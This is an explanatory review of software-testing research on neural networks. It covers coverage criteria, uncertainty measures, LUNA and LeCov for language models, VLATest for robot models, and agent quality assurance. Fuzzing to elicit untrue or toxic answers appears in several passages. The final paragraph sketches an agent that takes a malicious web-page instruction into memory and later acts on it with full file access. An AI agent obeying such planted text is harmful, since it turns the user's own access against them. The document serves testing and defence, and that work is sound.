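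Newer criteria have problems too. Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no thresholds or sections and instead measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) showed that this kind of coverage can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the suite. Yuan's team had tried to solve this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests.

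DeepGauge's criteria avoid this problem because once a test has reached a section or crossed a boundary, later tests can't undo that. They are therefore better suited to tracking a tester's progress, though a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the tester has found more faults.

### The same measures on language models

*Antidote or Placebo?*, from October 2026, makes two comparisons missing from the 2018 experiments. Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria, including multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, on transformers, the type of network behind current large language models. Their main models were BERT, T5 and Llama-2, all small and old by the standards of 2026. A text consists of many words or word pieces, so they averaged each neuron's output over the whole text before measuring coverage.

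They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. One set contained adversarial examples, which changed the model's answer, and the other contained noisy texts, with similar small changes that did not affect the answer. In one of their examples, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question did not affect the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" led the model to a wrong one.

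Adding adversarial texts raised coverage, as in the DeepGauge experiment, but adding noisy texts raised it almost as much. On models of Llama-2's type, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the adversarial texts and by 21.6 with the noisy ones. Over all criteria and model types, the adversarial texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones according to the abstract, 0.28% according to the results section, and about 0.23 percentage points if the figures in the results table are averaged. This tiny difference was statistically significant in many settings, so coverage is related to errors, but far too weakly for a tester to judge from it whether a suite is good at finding them.

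Coverage did better as a measure of variety. The team compared 5,000 different texts with suites made by repeatedly altering a small number of texts. Coverage ranked the suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting. It also rose in 30 of 33 combinations when a suite included two classes of text instead of one. Boundary and strong activation coverage always gave the expected order, while most of the failures came from NLC and from neuron coverage with low thresholds.

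The result on varied texts depends on the assumption that a more diverse test suite should have higher coverage. Ren's team took this assumption, along with the method, from the study that introduced NLC. Kim and colleagues had already disputed it, arguing that coverage and diversity aren't the same thing, so a criterion that ranks suites in a different order isn't necessarily wrong. The experiment is still useful for someone who wants a varied set of texts to label, because measuring coverage doesn't require labels, but it doesn't show that the more varied suite finds more faults.

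The last experiment tested whether coverage helps a fuzzer, this time with unguided fuzzing for comparison. Starting from 1,000 texts, the team generated 10,000 altered ones with each method and counted how many fooled the model:

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
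| All three | 2,045 |

Guidance by all three criteria together gave a gain of 4.56 percentage points over no guidance. This is the figure in the abstract, and the introduction's 3.35% is wrong. The combined guidance found about 29% more adversarial texts, a worthwhile improvement. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 texts.

However, the comparison controls for the number of generated texts but not for computing time. Fuzzing with all three criteria took about 265 seconds, and the team doesn't report how long unguided fuzzing took. If unguided fuzzing is much faster, a tester might find just as many failures in the same time by generating more random changes. Computing time matters more for models that write text, where the combined guidance took about 7,700 seconds.

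Ren and colleagues concluded that current criteria are useful for judging simple kinds of diversity but "largely a placebo" for revealing adversarial errors. They called for criteria designed for transformers, which Ma's group had already begun to develop with LeCov.

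## How has he extended testing to language models and robots?

Large language models, which Ma has studied since 2023, are harder to test than image classifiers because there is often no single right answer. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a tester who knows what is in a photograph can easily check its answer. But two good summaries of an article may share few words, and a summary with one wrong date can look almost the same as a correct one. Each answer therefore has to be judged individually, and several of Ma's experiments use another language model to do this, though that model can also make mistakes.

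Testers also have far more to observe in a language model than in an image classifier. ResNet-50, an image classifier with 94,000 neurons, needs only one pass per image. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Llama-7b, a small model, has 131,072 main internal values for a single token, and an answer may have hundreds of tokens.

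### Does uncertainty warn of wrong answers?

Giving different answers to the same question is one simple sign that a model is uncertain. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve ways to measure a model's uncertainty, including this one. Ma was the corresponding author, and the study appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2025.

Four of the methods use only the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in one answer. Six replace a token in the answer with likely alternatives and let the model continue from there. The other two make the model answer several more times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers differ. One of these two, the variation ratio for original prediction (VRO), is the average distance between the original answer y₀ and T new answers:

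VRO = [d(y₁, y₀) + … + d(y_T, y₀)] / T

The distance d is 0 for identical texts and larger for texts that differ more. In the paper's example, the original text is "I love machine learning." One of the three new texts is identical, so its distance is 0, and the other two each have a distance of 0.31. The VRO is (0 + 0.31 + 0.31) / 3, or about 0.21.

The team tested the methods on eight general models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, with two sets of questions, a summarization task and a translation task. They scored each answer by how close its meaning was to a reference answer, then checked whether the scores fell as uncertainty rose, with −1 being a perfect correlation. Repeated answering gave the strongest correlation in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and task, but in 18 of those 21 the correlation was weaker than −0.6. For GPT-4o, the best correlations from repeated answering were −0.56 on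 translation, −0.38 on summarization and −0.22 on each set of questions. The team used only 100 examples per task for models like GPT-4o, so the correlation of −0.22 has a margin of error of about 0.2 and the true value may be close to zero.

In one failure, Gemma 2 was asked to summarize an article in which a triathlete described her training, but it continued writing in her voice. It did much the same every time, so its uncertainty was low even though every answer was wrong. GPT-3.5 had the opposite problem with a story about a fire at a park. All five of its new summaries included the two important facts but added different details, so its uncertainty was high even though the summary was reliable.

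The scoring is also limited because one wrong name or date may barely change how similar two texts are in meaning. These correlations therefore don't directly show how well uncertainty detects false statements.

Programs are easier to judge because a tester can run them. Huang and colleagues measured how well uncertainty scores detected faulty programs using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty program gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With GPT-3.5, no method did better than 0.67 on one set of programming problems or 0.63 on the other. With GPT-4o mini, a method based on the least likely tokens reached 0.91 on the first set but only 0.58 on the second. A developer who tried only the first set could easily have trusted the method far too much. The methods were also better at catching programs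 that wouldn't run than programs that ran but gave wrong results.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations behind the models of late 2026. The team found uncertainty hard to use with models that were very good at a task, because their few mistakes were subtle. This suggests that the methods would do worse on today's models, except perhaps on much harder tasks. Repeated answering needs no access to a model's weights, so anyone who can send questions to a closed model can use it, though it requires five extra answers per question in this setup. The other methods need token probabilities, which the company running the model has to provide.

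### Mapping a model's internal states

Those who have a model's weights can also look for warning signs inside it. LUNA, which Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) presented in *LUNA*, does this by building a simplified map of the model's internal states. It runs the model on a set of examples and records its internal values at each token. It then compresses these values into far fewer numbers and groups similar ones into "abstract states". Each answer becomes a path from one state to the next, and LUNA counts how often the model makes each move:

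P(s → s′) = (number of moves from s to s′) / (number of moves out of s)

To detect false answers, LUNA also gives each state a truthfulness score, which is the average score of the example answers that passed through it. It flags a new answer if the average score along its path is low. When a model wrongly answered that water vapor is denser than air, for example, the average was only 0.04. The path entered an abnormal state at the word "denser", which gave some indication of where the answer went wrong. For unusual or adversarial inputs, LUNA instead uses how rare the moves between states are, because rare moves suggest that the input is unlike the examples used to build the map.

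The team tested up to 180 ways of building the map on three open models, Alpaca-7b, Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama 13B. These are some of the results, again measured by AUC:

| What LUNA had to detect | Model | Average AUC | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to general questions | Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Text in an unusual style | Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.85 |
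| Faulty programs, HumanEval problems | CodeLlama 13B | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Faulty programs, MBPP problems | CodeLlama 13B | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The best figures come from choosing among many maps after seeing how well each one worked. The averages also overstate performance, because they include only maps that showed a statistically significant difference between normal and abnormal cases. For false answers from Llama 2, only 33% of the maps showed one. Song and colleagues found that maps detected errors better when their state scores matched the real truthfulness more precisely, which might help a developer choose a good map. Still, an AUC of 0.69 for false answers is too low for anyone to rely on LUNA alone.

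LUNA needs a model's internal values, so only the model's developer, or an outsider the developer gives access to, could use it on a closed model. A map built on an open model wouldn't help, because each map describes the internal values of one particular network.

### Coverage for language models

*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) returns to the idea behind DeepGauge. (The first author is Xuan Xie, not Xiaofei Xie of DeepHunter.) It defines nine coverage criteria, but only three use neurons, and these track them over the whole answer. The first counts a neuron as covered if its output passes a threshold at any token, the second if this happens at more than a set number of tokens, and the third if the neuron is among the most active in its layer at any token.

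Four other criteria measure attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate each word to others in the text. A model has many attention heads, and each produces a long list of numbers at every token. LeCov summarizes each list by its mean, variance and two measures of shape, then applies DeepGauge's multisection coverage to each summary. The last two criteria do the same with measures of the model's uncertainty.

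The team used the criteria to guide fuzzing on two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The fuzzer works much like DeepHunter, but it alters prompts by replacing, deleting, inserting or swapping words or adding punctuation. It counts a defect if the model gives an untrue or toxic answer. On average, 76% of the tests guided by LeCov found a defect in Llama 2 7B, compared with 57% for the other methods. For Vicuna, the figures were 49% and 43%.

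One of the other methods ignored coverage and chose at random which prompts to keep for further changes, so comparing results with it shows how much the coverage guidance helped. On one set of questions for Llama 2 7B, random choice had a success rate of 60%, while the simplest neuron criterion reached 86%. This is stronger evidence than DeepHunter's, but some of the defects may not be real. Deleting a word can change a question's meaning, so an answer that is wrong for the original question may be right for the altered one.

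The same neuron criterion is much less useful for judging whether a test suite is thorough. On Llama 2 7B, it reached 91% with 1,000 prompts from just one category of question, and 99.6% with all categories. A developer who saw 91% might think the suite was nearly complete when most of the categories were missing.

Xuan Xie and colleagues also used the criteria to choose which tests to run first, with mixed results. On Llama 2 7B, the criterion based on the likelihood of the model's tokens did best on one set of questions but worse than random selection on two others. A developer with a new set of questions couldn't know in advance which result to expect. LeCov has the same access problem as LUNA and was tested on models just as old. The comparison with harmless noisy texts used in *Antidote or Placebo?* would be a harder test of LeCov's criteria.

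In October 2025, Ruoyu Sun, Da Song, Ma and others released a preprint on TRUSTVIS, a framework for evaluating several aspects of a language model's trustworthiness.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For each new image, it outputs how to move and turn the robot's hand and whether to open or close the gripper. Developers had usually tested these models on a few scenes arranged by hand. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead generated 18,604 scenes in a simulator for *VLATest*, which appeared at FSE in 2025.

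VLATest picks objects at random and checks that the task is possible, since a robot can't, for example, put an apple inside a Coke can. It then places the objects at random and can also add distracting objects or change the lighting and camera position. The simulator checks whether the robot succeeded. To pass the simplest task, for example, the robot has to lift the right object at least two centimeters and hold it there for five frames.

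The team tested seven models on four tasks, with 1,000 scenes per task in the main experiment:

| Task | Average success | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 12.8% | RT-1, 34.4% |
| Move one object near another | 6.0% | OpenVLA, 12.7% |
| Put one object on another | 1.2% | RT-1-X, 2.3% |
| Put one object into another | 0.5% | Three models, 1.1% |

The averages slightly understate how well the models can do, because three of the seven are versions of RT-1 saved at different points in training, and the earliest had hardly learned anything. But even the best results are poor. In earlier tests of six skills, RT-1 had succeeded 92% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the simulator, whose images don't look quite like the real ones RT-1 learned from.

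The robots often failed to find the right object. When asked to pick up a Pepsi can, RT-1-X succeeded if the can was alone but picked up a 7 Up can when two other cans were present. With four extra objects, average success at picking things up fell from 17.3% to about 8%. Whether the extra objects looked like the target made no significant difference. With objects that the models had not seen in training, success at this task fell from 12.8% to 3.3%. Rewording the instruction reduced success by about a third, although OpenVLA, which contains the language model Llama 2, still performed well.

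To study lighting and camera position, the team repeated each of the 1,434 successful runs three times with a change. The robots succeeded 61.3% of the time with light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, but only 34.0% of the time when the camera was moved by up to five centimeters and turned by up to five degrees about each axis. This is a serious weakness, since someone could easily knock a camera that far out of place. However, some of the original runs may have succeeded by luck, so the changes may not explain all of the failures.

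Wang and colleagues measured how much of the desk the target objects had covered, rather than neuron coverage, which they thought could take too much computing on models this large. They found that 1,000 scenes covered the whole desk and took this to mean that they had enough scenes, but the measure doesn't account for combinations of objects, lighting and camera positions. An advantage of the method is that testers don't need a model's weights. They only need to be able to run the model in the simulator, which they couldn't do with models that developers kept private, such as Google's RT-2 at the time.

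Newer robot models have much higher success rates on standard tests but share some of these weaknesses. *Libero-plus* later tested several of them and found that they were extremely sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, had three experts examine 908 successful runs by three newer models. One of these, π0, often performed the tasks badly even when it succeeded. The team had also looked at runs that VLATest counted as successes and found robots hitting objects, dropping them repeatedly or apparently succeeding by chance. VLATest's already low success rates may therefore overstate the robots' competence.

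### Driving and AI agents

Ma's recent work also covers other systems that act on a model's output. In April 2025, he, Xiongfei Wu and eight others released a preprint with an initial roadmap for foundation models in self-driving systems. dblp lists two more of his preprints from that year, both about language models that use other software, as AI agents do. In one, Yuheng Huang, Ma and others automatically generated tests for models that must make a series of calls to other programs. In the other, Zhenlan Ji, Ma and others studied what happens inside a model when it makes such calls.

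Agents need more than checks on single answers, because a sequence of steps that each look reasonable can still cause harm. An agent might read a malicious instruction on a web page, save it to memory and later act on it with full access to someone's files. A low uncertainty score wouldn't help much in this case, because an agent can consistently carry out the wrong instruction. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that the projects' quality assurance gave only partial protection against high-risk actions. They recommended testing whole workflows to see whether an agent stays within its intended limits.
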